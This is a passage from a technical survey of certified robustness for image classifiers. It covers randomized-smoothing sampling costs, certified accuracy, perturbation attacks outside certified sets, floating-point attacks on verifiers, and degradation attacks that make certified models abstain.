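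Predicting a class without certifying a radius is much faster. With 100 noisy copies, each ImageNet prediction took 0.15 seconds. The procedure abstains if the top two classes are too close to separate, which happened on 12% of the images with 100 copies, 4% with 1,000 and 1% with 10,000.

Newer papers mostly report the number of model runs, which is a more useful measure because it doesn't depend on the hardware. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (Lin, Mazumder and colleagues, 2026) gives 10,000 to 100,000 runs per input for tight bounds. *LipNeXt* gives thousands to tens of thousands, and cites this as the reason most evaluations cover at most 1,000 images. *AdaptDel* (2025), which randomly deletes parts of a sequence instead of adding noise as image methods do, uses 1,000 runs to predict and 4,000 to certify.

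Park, Joe-Wong and colleagues (2026), in *RRISE*, state that certifying the 50,000 images in ImageNet's test set would take over 1,500 GPU-hours. This figure is based on a 2019 time of 110 seconds per image, so it overstates the time on current hardware. Smaller models are also much faster. In Voráček's 2024 tests on CIFAR-10, a model run took about 65 microseconds, so 100,000 runs would take about 6.5 seconds.

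Graphics processors can process many noisy copies of an input at once, which shortens the wait but doesn't reduce the total computation. Lin and colleagues point out that small devices, such as those in robots, often lack the memory to do this and have to process the copies roughly one at a time.

Because the standard procedure uses a fixed number of samples, it takes 100,100 model runs for every input, whether the picture is clear or ambiguous and whether the result is a certificate or an abstention. An operator therefore knows in advance how much computing power each request will take, which is not true of branch and bound.

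### Staged sampling

For many inputs, the certifier needs far fewer than 100,000 runs. Suppose the true share of votes is 0.5 and the certifier only has to determine whether it is above 0.4. Voráček calculates that 1,000 runs already reduce the chance of a wrong conclusion to about two in a billion.

The certifier can't simply check the votes as they arrive and stop when the result looks good, because each extra check raises the chance of certifying a wrong result by luck. Adaptive methods save runs by stopping early in a way that keeps the total chance of error below α.

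Horváth and colleagues did this in stages. The operator chooses a target radius r, and the certifier takes up to four batches of new noisy copies, of 100, 1,000, 10,000 and 120,000. After each batch, it certifies the input if the lower bound on p is high enough for r, gives up if even an upper bound is too low, and otherwise moves to the next batch. Each batch gets a quarter of the allowed error.

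For example, a target radius of σ requires p to be above 0.841. If the candidate class wins at least 96 of the first 100 votes, the certifier issues the certificate. If the class wins 70 or fewer, the certifier abstains. If it wins between 71 and 95, the certifier runs the model on 1,000 new copies.

Horváth and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10 with σ = 0.25. Some models were trained only on noisy images, while others were also trained to give consistent answers across noisy copies of the same image.

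| Target radius | Training | Ended after batch 1 | Batch 2 | Batch 3 | Batch 4 | Reduction in runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | Noise only | 75.4% | 16.0% | 5.6% | 3.0% | 20 times |
| 0.25 | Consistency | 84.8% | 10.8% | 2.6% | 1.8% | 34 times |
| 0.75 | Noise only | 48.8% | 11.6% | 29.4% | 10.2% | 6 times |
| 0.75 | Consistency | 32.4% | 8.2% | 49.4% | 10.0% | 5 times |

The reduction in model runs is smaller at the larger radius, 0.75, because that is 3σ, and even 1,000 unanimous votes are too few to certify a radius of 3σ. The first two batches can therefore only lead to an early abstention, and every certificate takes at least 10,000 more runs. The paper's headline 55-fold reduction comes from the smallest radius tested, with a model that averaged ten networks.

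The computation is also spread very unevenly across inputs. In the first row of the table, the average input takes about 4,900 runs, but the 3% of inputs that reach the last batch account for about 80% of all the computation. Each of them takes about 131,000 runs, 31% more than the fixed procedure.

### Input-specific sample sizes

Chen and colleagues' certifier still reports a radius without a target set in advance. It first runs the model on 1% of the maximum number of copies, such as 1,000 out of 100,000, to get a rough range for p. It then looks up the smallest sample size that would keep the loss of radius, compared with using the maximum, below a limit the operator chooses.

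On ImageNet with σ = 1 and a permitted loss of 0.05, the average number of runs per image fell from 100,000 to about 26,000, and the time for 500 images fell from 962 minutes to 250. On CIFAR-10 the average was 21,000 to 22,000 runs. Giving every ImageNet image 26,000 runs takes the same time, but some images lose as much as 0.35 of their radius. The fixed number certified slightly more images at small radii, with 41.0% against 40.6% at radius zero.

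This method uses the most runs on the inputs that are easiest for the model, because extra runs increase the radius most when the vote is nearly unanimous. At σ = 1, an image whose first 1,000 copies all get the same label needs about 82,000 runs under this rule, while an image with an evenly split vote needs almost none after the first batch. Voráček calls the limit on the lost radius heuristic. It relies on the rough range from the first batch, so it is not a strict guarantee.

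### Confidence sequences

An ordinary confidence bound is valid only for a sample size that the certifier fixes beforehand. A confidence sequence gives a range for p after every run, and the probability that all of these ranges contain the true value is at least 1 − α. The certifier can therefore stop as soon as the range lies entirely above or below the value needed for the target radius. It can also continue if 100,000 runs aren't enough, which the standard procedure doesn't allow because its single bound already uses up the permitted error probability α.

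Voráček built such sequences in two ways. One is to update the range only after 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on runs, and to give the k-th update an error of α/(k(k + 1)), so that the total error never exceeds α however long the sampling continues.

The other method is based on betting. For each possible value of p, imagine a game in which a correct bet that a noisy copy will vote for the candidate pays 1/p times the stake, and a correct bet that it won't pays 1/(1 − p) times. If p is the true probability, the game is fair, and the chance of ever multiplying the starting money by 1/α is at most α. With α = 0.001, the certifier can rule out any p at which its bets have multiplied the starting money by 1,000. If every copy votes for the candidate, a player who bets everything on it doubles their money each time against p = 0.5, and passes 1,000 times the starting amount after ten votes. The real strategy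 has to learn the odds from earlier votes, so it takes a little longer.

Voráček compared both with staged sampling on CIFAR-10, using a model smoothed with σ = 1. The table gives the average number of runs and the time needed to decide whether an input can be certified at a given radius.

| Radius | Staged sampling | Doubling intervals | Betting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1,976 (0.13 s) | 635 (0.05 s) | 531 (0.05 s) |
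| 1.25 | 3,593 (0.23 s) | 2,557 (0.19 s) | 2,169 (0.17 s) |
| 2 | 4,623 (0.30 s) | 2,670 (0.21 s) | 2,130 (0.17 s) |

The betting method needed between 1.7 and 3.7 times fewer runs than staged sampling, and at least 46 times fewer than the usual 100,000. These savings come from asking only a yes-or-no question about one radius. When Voráček instead estimated p with a range no wider than 0.01, both of his methods needed almost 200,000 runs on average.

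Park and colleagues found much smaller savings when they tested methods of this kind on CIFAR-10 with a budget of 10,000 runs. A method that chose a sample size for each input used 5,883 runs on average, and one that stopped early used 7,281. They chose strict settings and were promoting a competing method, but the result shows how much the savings depend on the required precision.

### Which inputs cost the most

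The number of runs needed to distinguish p from a threshold grows roughly with the inverse square of the distance between them, so halving the distance roughly quadruples the runs needed. If p lies exactly on the threshold, a confidence sequence may never exclude the threshold, so the operator has to limit the number of runs.

| Procedure | Average runs per input | Most runs on one input | Costliest inputs |
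|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed sample size | 100,100 | 100,100 | All the same |
| Staged sampling | 4,900 (CIFAR-10, radius 1σ) | 131,200 | Close to the target radius |
| Input-specific sizes | 26,000 (ImageNet, loss up to 0.05) | 100,000 | Near-unanimous votes |
| Confidence sequences | 531 to 2,169 (CIFAR-10, radius up to 2σ) | No limit unless the operator sets one | Close to the target radius |

The averages come from different models and tasks, so they can't be used to rank the methods. But with every adaptive method, the number of model runs depends on the input, and an attacker who can move inputs towards the region that needs more runs could push that number to its maximum.

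### Replacing the samples with a prediction

Some recent methods avoid most of the runs by predicting the result of the vote. Park and colleagues trained a second network to estimate the vote shares from a single run on the original image. They measured how far it overestimated on a separate set of images and subtracted a safety margin from all later predictions. The method's certified accuracy was within 0.84 percentage points of that of sampling with 10,000 runs. Preparing the training data takes so much computation that the method reduces total computation only after 50,000 to 100,000 inputs.

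However, the main comparison allowed both the second network and sampling an error rate of 25%, rather than the usual 0.1%. The guarantee also holds only if the inputs the system receives resemble those used to set the safety margin. Park and colleagues say that operators may need to reset the margin when the inputs change, and an attacker could change them deliberately.

*Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) makes a similar trade, reducing the total from 2,000 runs to 51. Fifty runs choose the answer and one produces the certificate. In exchange, its method limits the error rate over inputs as a whole rather than for each input separately.

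Lin and colleagues approximate how noise spreads through the network by treating the network as linear around the input, so one run replaces the many noisy ones. They report that certification takes nearly ten times less computation on standard image sets and runs up to 494 times faster on small devices. Their confidence bound uses samples from the approximate distribution instead of the network's own votes, so the certificate is only as reliable as the approximation.

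## How strong are today's guarantees, and what do they leave out?

Even with all this computation, certification protects only some inputs, and only against small changes. How many it protects depends on the images, the distance measure and the training method.

### Certified accuracy in 2026

On CIFAR-10, a dataset of small colour photographs in ten classes, the network in Ladner and colleagues' large test classified 83.5% of the unaltered images correctly. At a radius of 2/255, α,β-CROWN certified 66.0% of the images and left 6.6% undecided, so the network is both correct and robust on between 66.0% and 72.6% of them.

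Certified accuracy is much lower at the other common limit, 8/255. *Breaking certified defenses* (Ghiasi, Shafahi and Goldstein, 2020) lists results for networks trained with CROWN-IBP, a form of certified training based on interval bounds. The best certified accuracy was 48% at 2/255 and 29% at 8/255. The 2/255 figure has since risen to 66%, and the 8/255 figure has presumably risen too.

Developers of uncertified defences instead report the share of images that the model still classifies correctly under known attacks. Mangal, Leino and colleagues (2023) point out in *Is Certifying ℓp Robustness Still Worthwhile?* that this figure is an upper bound on the model's robustness, while certified accuracy is a lower bound. A better attack can reduce the accuracy measured under attack but not the certified accuracy.

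*Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (2026) reports that randomised smoothing and Lipschitz networks are the leading methods when changes to the input are limited by straight-line distance. Cohen and colleagues reached 49% certified accuracy on ImageNet at radius 0.5 in 2019. In *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!* (2022), Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues raised this to 71% by using an image generator to remove the noise from each copy of an image before classifying it. *Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* (2025), which builds on the same approach, reports that the classifier in this kind of system correctly labels 88.6% of unaltered images.

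The 2025 experiments certified only 250 images. With a sample that small, chance can shift a measured accuracy of 70% by nearly six points in either direction.

A Lipschitz network limits how fast its scores can change. If moving the input by a distance d can move the scores by at most L × d, the certified radius for straight-line distance is

R = margin / (√2 × L).

With a margin of 0.8 and L = 1, the radius is about 0.57. Developers know L in advance, so certifying an input takes only one run of the model. Finding a small enough L is difficult. The easy method multiplies the limits of all the layers, so 20 layers that could each double a change give an L of about a million and a radius too small to be useful. Developers therefore build each layer so that it cannot enlarge a change, which makes the network harder to train well. *LipNeXt* reports that scaling such networks from about 32 million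 parameters to between one and two billion raised certified accuracy on ImageNet at radius 1 by up to eight points over earlier Lipschitz networks.

Even the larger of these radii cover only small changes to an image. A photograph of 224 × 224 pixels has 150,528 colour values. Raising every value by one step on the 0–255 scale, which nobody would notice, moves the image a distance of about 1.5, three times the radius at which Carlini and colleagues certified 71%.

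### Attacks outside the perturbation set

An attacker doesn't have to use the same measure of distance as the certifier. Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025) work out in the ICML paper *Position* how a certificate for one measure carries over to another. If a certificate has radius r in straight-line distance and the input has n values, it rules out only attacks that change each value by at most r/√n. For the photograph above, a radius of 0.5 gives a limit of 0.0013, or a third of one level. The certificate therefore gives almost no protection against an attacker who changes every pixel slightly. Cullen and colleagues add that certificates of this type are unlikely to cover rotating or shifting the image.

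Ghiasi and colleagues built an attack, the Shadow Attack, that makes use of this gap. It looks for a change that pushes the image deep into a wrong class, and it limits how visible the change is instead of how large it is. Three penalties keep the change inconspicuous:

- one for altering the average colour,
- one for differences between neighbouring pixels, so that the change is smooth,
- and one for changing red, green and blue by different amounts, so that the image mostly gets lighter or darker.

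The altered image looks like the original with some soft shadows on it. In one example, a smoothed classifier labelled a black swan as a hook and certified that label.

To attack randomised smoothing, the researchers adjusted the image until the model favoured a wrong class on a batch of 400 noisy copies, so the wrong class also won the certifier's vote. When the classifier didn't abstain, the version of the attack that could change colours always succeeded, and a greyscale version succeeded 98.5% of the time.

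| Images | Noise σ | Mean certified radius, natural images | Mean certified radius, Shadow Attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.12 | 0.14 | 0.22 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.35 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.50 | 0.47 | 0.65 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1.00 | 0.78 | 0.85 |
| ImageNet | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.31 |
| ImageNet | 0.50 | 0.61 | 0.38 |
| ImageNet | 1.00 | 1.04 | 0.64 |

On CIFAR-10, the doctored images got larger radii than the genuine ones at every noise level. An operator who demanded a larger radius to keep them out would therefore reject more genuine images than fakes. On ImageNet, the doctored images got larger radii only at the lowest noise level, but the researchers tried only ten target classes there to save computation, so a full search might have found larger radii.

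The attack also worked on the CROWN-IBP networks. At 8/255, the nine smaller networks issued certificates for wrong labels on an average of 33% of the attack images, while they certified the right label on only 28% of natural images. (At 2/255, the paper's text gives about 15% for the attack, but its table implies close to half.)

All of these certificates are correct, because every image near the doctored one gets the same label, as guaranteed. They don't apply to the original image, which lies outside that region.

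### Rounding errors

Proofs of robustness usually assume exact arithmetic, but computers round numbers to a limited number of digits. In the common 64-bit floating-point format, 2⁵³ + 1 rounds to 2⁵³, so calculating 2⁵³ + 1 − 2⁵³ from left to right gives 0, while 2⁵³ − 2⁵³ + 1 gives 1. Such rounding can make a computed radius slightly larger than the true one.

*Getting a-Round Guarantees* describes an attack that looks for inputs in that gap. It moves the input by exactly the computed radius in the direction where the margin falls fastest, then tries many inputs that differ from the result only in the last few digits. If one of them changes the prediction and still counts as inside the radius, the certificate is false.

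The success rate depends on how the distance is measured. In the weak setting, ordinary software computes the distance and can also round it down. In the strong setting, the true distance must provably lie within the radius.

| Target | Weak setting | Strong setting |
|---|---|---|
| Random linear classifiers | just over 50% | about 5% |
| Linear classifiers, pairs of MNIST digits | up to 23.24% | up to 0.16% |
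| Small MNIST network, mixed-integer certifier | 15.83% | not tested |
| Tiny MNIST network, β-CROWN | 2.6% | not tested |
| Randomised smoothing, MNIST | up to 21.11% | not tested |

The random linear classifiers are the best case for the attacker. The frequently quoted 15% is for a network with 100 hidden units, and only in the weak setting.

The practical danger is usually small. In one example, the rounding error was in the 13th decimal place, and an attacker who can change an image by 0.5 can probably also change it by 0.5000000000001. But the errors grow with the number of operations and the size of the numbers, and in an artificial case the computed radius was wrong by about 1,000. Subtracting a small safety margin from every radius doesn't work in general, because it's easy to construct a linear classifier that an attacker can fool even within the radius minus 0.1. Instead, the researchers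 compute a range for every number, always rounding outwards, and use the lower end of the radius's range as the certified radius. For random linear classifiers, this cut the attack's success rate to zero.

### The verified network and the deployed network

If a verifier rounds carefully, its proof holds for an ideal network that uses exact arithmetic. But the deployed network rounds at every step, and its output can depend on the order in which it adds numbers. A network's supplier can exploit this difference.

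Zombori, Bánhelyi and colleagues (2021), in *Fooling a Complete Neural Network Verifier*, attacked the mixed-integer certifier built by Tjeng and colleagues. They gave a digit classifier a unit that computes ω + 1 − ω for a very large ω. The unit outputs 0 if rounding loses the 1, and 1 otherwise, so it works as a hidden switch. They used it to hide behaviour that starts when the top left pixel, which is always black in MNIST, is brighter than 5% of the maximum. The certifier missed this behaviour because its arithmetic lost the 1. As a defence, they proposed adding tiny random changes to the network's weights, but they suspected that other attacks of this kind were possible.

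Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, found switches that respond to the computer instead of the image. One type detects whether the computer uses 32-bit or 64-bit numbers. Another detects the order of addition, which varies with the hardware, the software library and the number of images processed at once. One of their networks, running in PyTorch on a graphics card, classified 98.11% of the test images correctly in batches of ten, but 0.11% when it received them one at a time.

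Researchers tested eight certifiers, including β-CROWN and other leading tools, on 100 digits. All eight caught the easiest order-based switch but missed the precision switch and the hardest order-based one. However, the hardest order-based switch never activated in any environment the researchers tried.

This attack requires control over the network, so it mainly concerns operators who buy a model or rely on an outside body to approve one. An operator who trains and certifies a model in-house faces only accidental differences, which are usually tiny. Szász and colleagues think certifiers will have to assume a particular deployment environment. If that environment adds numbers in a fixed order, interval bounds computed in the same order and precision also hold for the deployed program. If the order can vary, a certifier has to cover every possible order, and they suspect finding the worst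 one is NP-hard.

### Does certification make a system secure?

Cullen and colleagues argue that certified robustness doesn't yet provide security, and that certificates may even do harm. Their main point is that a certificate measures the distance to the nearest input with a different prediction, so it cannot show whether someone has tampered with the input. For example, a model that ignores its input and returns the same class 75% of the time would get a certificate of radius 0.67σ for every image under randomised smoothing, however inaccurate it was. In their view, a certifier gives an operator reliable information only when a certificate is missing.

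They also warn that certificates can help an attacker who can see them by showing where not to look for adversarial examples, so they recommend giving the certificates only to trusted users. Above all, they worry that the word "guarantee" will lead operators to neglect other protections, turning certification into "security theater".

Mangal and colleagues had defended certification two years earlier. They accept that attackers aren't limited to small changes, but regard robustness to small changes as a minimum requirement. Nobody can define exactly which images look the same to a person, and if a second model made that judgement, an attacker could fool both models at once. Certification ends the arms race between attackers and defenders when the limit on changes can be defined.

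Two theorems give the guarantees of certification. Under the first, certified accuracy measured before deployment is a lower bound on the model's accuracy against any attacker who stays within epsilon. This assumes that inputs from different classes are at least 2 epsilon apart and that the correct label doesn't change within epsilon of an input. The second theorem covers runtime certification: if the system returns an answer, the input is not an adversarial example.

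The second theorem is consistent with the Shadow Attack because it assumes that the attacker stays within epsilon of the original image, and the Shadow Attack doesn't. Cullen and colleagues agree that the guarantee holds within that limit, but the two groups disagree about how much it is worth if an attacker can ignore the limit.

Mangal and colleagues say that smoothing takes too much computation to use at runtime, and that Lipschitz networks are the right choice. Cullen and colleagues reply to this kind of objection that an operator can spread the noisy copies of an input over any number of processors. Both are right, but spreading the copies shortens the wait without reducing the total computation, and the total matters more for a service that attackers might flood with requests.

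Mangal and colleagues want more research on training networks that are easy to certify. They cite a proof that, if the classes are far enough apart, some function is perfectly accurate and robust and has a Lipschitz certificate equal to each input's exact distance from the decision boundary. The proof shows only that such a function exists, and finding it may take a far larger network. The measured gaps between ordinary and certified accuracy are still wide. Cullen and colleagues would rather see tests on realistic data, fair comparisons of time and memory, code that outsiders can audit and plainer descriptions of what certificates cover.

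The fear of false confidence has the least supporting evidence. Cullen and colleagues base it on an analogy with differential privacy, a mathematical guarantee about personal data that companies can advertise. Mangal and colleagues acknowledge that few practitioners use certified defences, so few operators could have been misled.

### How often a certificate is available

Mangal and colleagues' runtime theorem covers only the answers a system returns, so a system that abstained on every input would satisfy it. They acknowledge in a footnote that a failed check guarantees nothing and that an attacker can exploit failed checks to make the model less useful.

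Certified accuracy roughly indicates how often certificates will be available on inputs like the test images. Even without an attacker, a system that required certificates would withhold about one in five of the correct answers from the CIFAR-10 network above. An operator also can't tell from one image's certificate how many of the next thousand images will get one, or how long the certifier will spend on them.

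## Can an attacker make a certified model refuse inputs it classifies correctly?

An attacker can do this with a degradation attack, a small change to an input that leaves the prediction correct but makes certification fail. A system that answers only when it has a certificate then abstains. Leino and colleagues report that such attacks worked against leading certified defences. These attacks change only the input, whereas the planted triggers that Lorenz and colleagues studied require tampering with the model's training.

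The linear model from the first section shows the effect. Its margin is g(x) = 2·x1 − x2, and a change of up to epsilon in each coordinate can lower the margin by 3 epsilon. With epsilon = 0.2, the certifier therefore issues a certificate only if g is above 0.6. The genuine input (0.5, 0.2) has a margin of 0.8, so it gets a certificate.

An attacker lowers x1 by 0.2 and raises x2 by 0.2, which gives (0.3, 0.4). The margin there is 0.2, so the model still answers A, which is still correct. But the system abstains because the margin is below 0.6. The perturbation set around the moved input contains (0.1, 0.6), where the margin is −0.4 and the model answers B. The calculation is exact, so the abstention is not caused by a loose bound.

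### Why the prediction must hold out to twice the radius

The input (0.1, 0.6) differs from the genuine input by 0.4 in each coordinate, which is twice epsilon. The attacker moved the input half of that distance, and the certifier covered the other half by checking every point within epsilon of the moved input.

This happens with every sound certifier. Suppose some input y within 2 epsilon of the genuine input x gets a different answer from x. Let m be the point halfway between them. It lies within epsilon of x, so the attacker can submit it, and it also lies within epsilon of y. The model gives x and y different answers, so its answer on m must differ from at least one of them. The perturbation set around m therefore contains two different answers, and no sound certifier can issue a certificate for m. (If the model's answer on m differs from its answer on x, the attacker has found an ordinary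 adversarial example, and the system still abstains.)

Suppose the model gives the same answer everywhere within 2 epsilon of x. Wherever an attacker of strength epsilon moves the input, the perturbation set around the new position lies inside that region, so a complete certifier will certify it, given enough time. With such a certifier, a runtime check at radius epsilon therefore withstands every attacker of strength epsilon exactly when the prediction is constant within 2 epsilon of the genuine input. More generally, if the attacker can move the input by d and the certifier checks radius r, the prediction has to be constant within d + r.

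The same argument applies to digital images, even though their pixels take only whole-number levels. If x and y differ by 7 levels at some pixel and epsilon is 4 levels, the attacker can set that pixel 3 levels from one and 4 from the other.

Leino and colleagues call this kind of defence inherently over-cautious. In the linear example, the certifier rejects (0.3, 0.4) because the original input might have been (0.1, 0.6), even though (0.1, 0.6) may never occur as a genuine input. The certifier can't rule out such points because it has no list of which inputs could be genuine.

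### How small a change is enough

In the linear example, the attacker changed the input more than necessary. The model refuses once the margin falls from 0.8 to 0.6, which takes a change of 0.067 to each coordinate, a third of the permitted 0.2. Changing the answer would take 0.267 per coordinate, which is more than the attacker is allowed.

Write R for the distance from a genuine input to the nearest input with a different answer. With a complete certifier, three things can happen:

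- If R is at most epsilon, the system abstains even without an attack.
- If R is between epsilon and 2 epsilon, the system answers normally, but an attacker can force an abstention by moving the input a distance of R − epsilon towards the nearest input with a different answer.
- If R is more than 2 epsilon, the attacker can't prevent a certificate.

The attacker gains from inputs in the middle group. They count as certified in any test before deployment, but a tiny change is enough to make the model refuse those whose certified radius is only slightly above epsilon.

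### Loose certifiers are easier to attack

An incomplete certifier fails to certify some robust inputs, so an attacker can make the model refuse more inputs. The fast certifier for the linear model in the first section, which computes the range of each class's score separately, issues a certificate only if g is above 5 epsilon. An attacker can lower g by 3 epsilon, so a genuine input needs g above 8 epsilon to be safe from refusal, compared with 6 epsilon under the exact calculation.

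| Certifier | Largest epsilon with a certificate for (0.5, 0.2) | Largest epsilon that withstands the attack |
|---|---|---|
| Exact calculation | 0.267 | 0.133 |
| Separate score ranges | 0.16 | 0.1 |

At epsilon = 0.12, both certifiers accept the genuine input, but the attacker can lower the margin to 0.44. The exact calculation still gives a certificate because it requires a margin above 0.36, while the fast one requires a margin above 0.6 and fails.

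With linear bounds, an attacker can sometimes force an abstention on an input whose answer never changes at any distance. Take a model with one input and one ReLU, and let its margin be

m(x) = ReLU(x) − 0.9x + 0.2.

This never falls below 0.2, so every input is robust at every radius. A CROWN-style certifier replaces the ReLU with a line of slope 1 if the range of x extends further above zero than below, and with a line of slope 0 if it extends further below.

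With a genuine input of x = 0.1 and an epsilon of 0.5, the range runs from −0.4 to 0.6, so the certifier picks slope 1. The bound is 0.1x + 0.2, which is at least 0.16, so the input is certified. If an attacker moves x to −0.1, the range runs from −0.6 to 0.4, and the certifier picks slope 0. The bound becomes −0.9x + 0.2, which falls to −0.16, so the system abstains.

The genuine input has a certificate at twice the radius. For x between −0.9 and 1.1, the certifier picks slope 1 and gets a bound of 0.11. With this type of certifier, a certificate at 2 epsilon doesn't always protect an input from refusal, because the certifier can succeed on a large set and fail on a smaller one inside it. A certifier that searches for a good slope would choose 0.9 and prove the claim everywhere.

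Interval bounds and Lipschitz networks don't have this problem. The range that interval bounds compute for a smaller set is never wider than the range for a larger set that contains it. In a Lipschitz network, moving the input by a distance d lowers the computed radius by at most d, so an input with a computed radius above 2 epsilon keeps a radius above epsilon after an attacker moves it by up to epsilon.

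Randomised smoothing behaves in the same way, apart from random variation in the sampling. Suppose σ is 0.5 and the system requires a radius of 0.5, so the leading class needs more than 84.1% of the votes. A photograph with 95% of the votes has a radius of 0.82 and passes. An attacker who moves it by 0.5 can lower the share to as little as 74%. The smoothed classifier still gives the right answer, but the system abstains. To be sure of passing after such an attack, the photograph needs more than 97.7% of the votes beforehand.

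### Building the attack

An attacker can use ordinary tools for finding adversarial examples, such as projected gradient descent, which Mangal and colleagues call a well-known baseline attack. The attack repeatedly moves the input a small step in the direction that lowers the margin fastest and pulls the input back whenever it leaves the permitted ball.

The proof above gives a simple recipe:

1. Search for an input with a different answer within 2 epsilon of the genuine input, instead of the usual epsilon.
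2. Submit the point halfway between the two.

The attacker can run the search with only the model, because no sound certifier can certify the halfway point. This holds for both interval bounds and branch and bound, however long the certifier runs.

A more direct method is to attack the certifier. Let B(z) be the certifier's lower bound on the margin over the ball of radius epsilon around z. The attacker searches within epsilon of x for the z that minimises B(z), and succeeds when B(z) is zero or less. In the linear example, B(z) = g(z) − 0.6, and the attack lowers it from 0.2 to −0.4.

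This method also finds inputs that fail only because the certifier is loose, so it can succeed where the halfway recipe can't. It is easiest when the attacker can compute how B changes with the input. For a Lipschitz network, B is the ordinary margin minus a constant, so lowering the margin is enough. Interval bounds are simple formulas, so the attacker can compute how they change too. Smoothing takes more work because the attacker must average over many noisy copies of the input at each step.

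The halfway recipe is the natural choice against branch and bound. A branch-and-bound result comes from a long search rather than a smooth formula, so it gives an attacker little guidance on which way to move the input.

### What the attacker has to know and control

The recipes above assume that the attacker has a copy of the model, including its weights, and controls the whole input. Mangal and colleagues concede that the usual threat model is too strong because it lets an attacker change every pixel at will. Someone who uploads a file can do that, but someone who puts a sticker on a road sign can change only part of the image.

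An attacker without a copy of the model can still learn from the system's refusals. In the linear example, suppose the system either answers or abstains and reveals nothing else. It starts to abstain when the attacker lowers x1 alone by 0.1 or raises x2 alone by 0.2. The attacker now knows which way to move each coordinate, and that changing x1 has twice the effect of changing x2 by the same amount.

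Images are harder, because a 32 × 32 colour photograph has 3,072 values and changing one of them slightly rarely has an effect the attacker can see. The attacker would have to change many values at once and keep the changes that help. The Square Attack, which Mangal and colleagues list as part of a standard test suite, does this against ordinary classifiers. It uses the model's scores, so a system that reveals its scores or certified radii would make the search much easier. The geometry shows that queries can be enough in principle, but not how many an image classifier would take.

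Another option is to train a substitute model, attack that, and send the same altered input to the real system. A copied attack is less accurate, but forcing an abstention takes less accuracy than changing the answer. For a linear model with a limit on the change to each coordinate, the attacker only has to guess whether to raise or lower each coordinate. Let s be the share of the total weight on which the guess is right. The attack lowers the margin by (2s − 1) times the maximum, so the system abstains if

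s ≥ R / (2 epsilon).

For an input with R = 1.2 epsilon, the attacker needs 60%, and blind guessing gets about 50%. For R = 1.5 epsilon, the attacker needs 75%. Even a perfect guess could not change the predicted class on either input. In the two-coordinate example, R is 0.267 and the attacker needs two thirds. Guessing x1 correctly and x2 wrongly gives (0.3, 0), where the margin is exactly 0.6, just enough to prevent certification. Neural networks are not linear, so the formula is only a rough guide to how attacks on them would transfer.

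### How much more often the system abstains

A test before deployment can bound the damage without running any attack. If the certifier is complete, the abstention rate on genuine inputs is the share of test inputs with R at most epsilon. When someone attacks every input, the rate is the share with R at most 2 epsilon.

With an incomplete certifier, the second rate lies between two measurable figures. It is at least the share of inputs for which a search finds a different answer within 2 epsilon, because moving any of these inputs halfway to the point found makes the model refuse. For interval bounds and Lipschitz networks, it is at most the share of inputs without a certificate at 2 epsilon. Running an attack gives a figure between these two, which can be too low if the attack misses some inputs.

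The effect of an attack depends on how the radii are distributed. If they are spread evenly up to well beyond 2 epsilon, an attack doubles the abstention rate. If most of them lie just above epsilon, the rate rises far more, and a model that does very well in the usual tests could lose most of its certificates. Certified training may cause this clustering, since it rewards a network for being provably right within epsilon and does little to increase the radius further.

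In the large CIFAR-10 test of the 2026 verification competition, α,β-CROWN certified 66.0% of the images at 2/255. If a runtime check used a radius of 1/255 and an attacker could change each pixel by up to 1/255, 66.0% of all test images would still get the right answer, provided that the certifier finished in time. If both limits were 2/255, the share would be the certified accuracy at 4/255, which can only be lower.

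### Does the check help at all under attack?

Without a runtime check, the model answers every input, and an attacker can't change its answer on any input with R above epsilon. Adding the check turns wrong answers into abstentions, but it also lets the attacker turn some right answers into abstentions.

Suppose a model correctly classifies 1,000 genuine inputs whose radii are spread evenly from 0 to 4 epsilon. Suppose also that the certifier is complete and that an attacker of strength epsilon can alter every input.

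| Radius of the runtime check | Abstentions without an attack | Right answer guaranteed | At worst an abstention | At worst a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No check | 0 | 750 | 0 | 250 |
| Epsilon / 2 | 125 | 625 | 250 | 125 |
| Epsilon | 250 | 500 | 500 | 0 |
| 2 epsilon | 500 | 250 | 750 | 0 |

A check at epsilon prevents all 250 possible wrong answers, but it also lets the attacker block 250 right answers that they couldn't otherwise have affected. Whether this tradeoff is worthwhile depends on how much worse a wrong answer is than an abstention.

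The row for epsilon / 2 is a compromise. *Globally-Robust Neural Networks* (2021) describes models that abstain in this way and notes that building them from most existing certifiers severely reduces performance or usefulness, partly because those certifiers are slow.

In *Globally-Robust Neural Networks*, a model returns a prediction only if it is certified at epsilon / 2, half the target radius. Half can be enough because, when two inputs within epsilon of each other are both certified at epsilon / 2, their midpoint lies in both certified balls, so the model gives both inputs the same answer.

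The protection therefore covers a doctored input only if the genuine one would also have been certified. Suppose epsilon is again 0.2 and a genuine input to the linear model has a margin of 0.2. The system gives no answer for it, because the check at 0.1 requires a margin of more than 0.3 in either direction. An attacker can lower the margin to −0.4, and the system then returns B with a valid certificate.

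### Certifying at twice the radius

The remedy is to train the model to be robust at 2 epsilon and measure its certified accuracy at that radius before deployment, while keeping the runtime check at epsilon. Raising the radius of the runtime check would make the problem worse, because a check at 2 epsilon lets an attacker of strength epsilon block every input with R up to 3 epsilon (last row of the table).

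The runtime check stays the same, so certifying an input with interval bounds or a Lipschitz network takes no longer than before, but accuracy falls. To keep answering under attacks of 4/255, an operator would need a network certifiable at 8/255, and the best CROWN-IBP network from 2020 could be certified on fewer than a third of CIFAR-10 images at that radius.

With randomised smoothing, the simplest way to double the radius is to double the noise, which would double every radius if the vote shares stayed the same. In the ImageNet experiments of Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, however, each doubling of the noise lowered accuracy on unaltered images by ten points or more.

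The distance between classes also sets a limit that no training can remove. A model can be correct and certifiable at epsilon on every genuine input only if genuine inputs of different classes are more than 2 epsilon apart, since otherwise their perturbation sets would overlap. To withstand degradation attacks as well, its prediction must be constant within 2 epsilon of each genuine input, so the classes must be more than 4 epsilon apart. If the closest classes are 3 epsilon apart, a model could be correct and certifiable on every genuine input, but an attacker could still make it abstain by perturbing some of those inputs.

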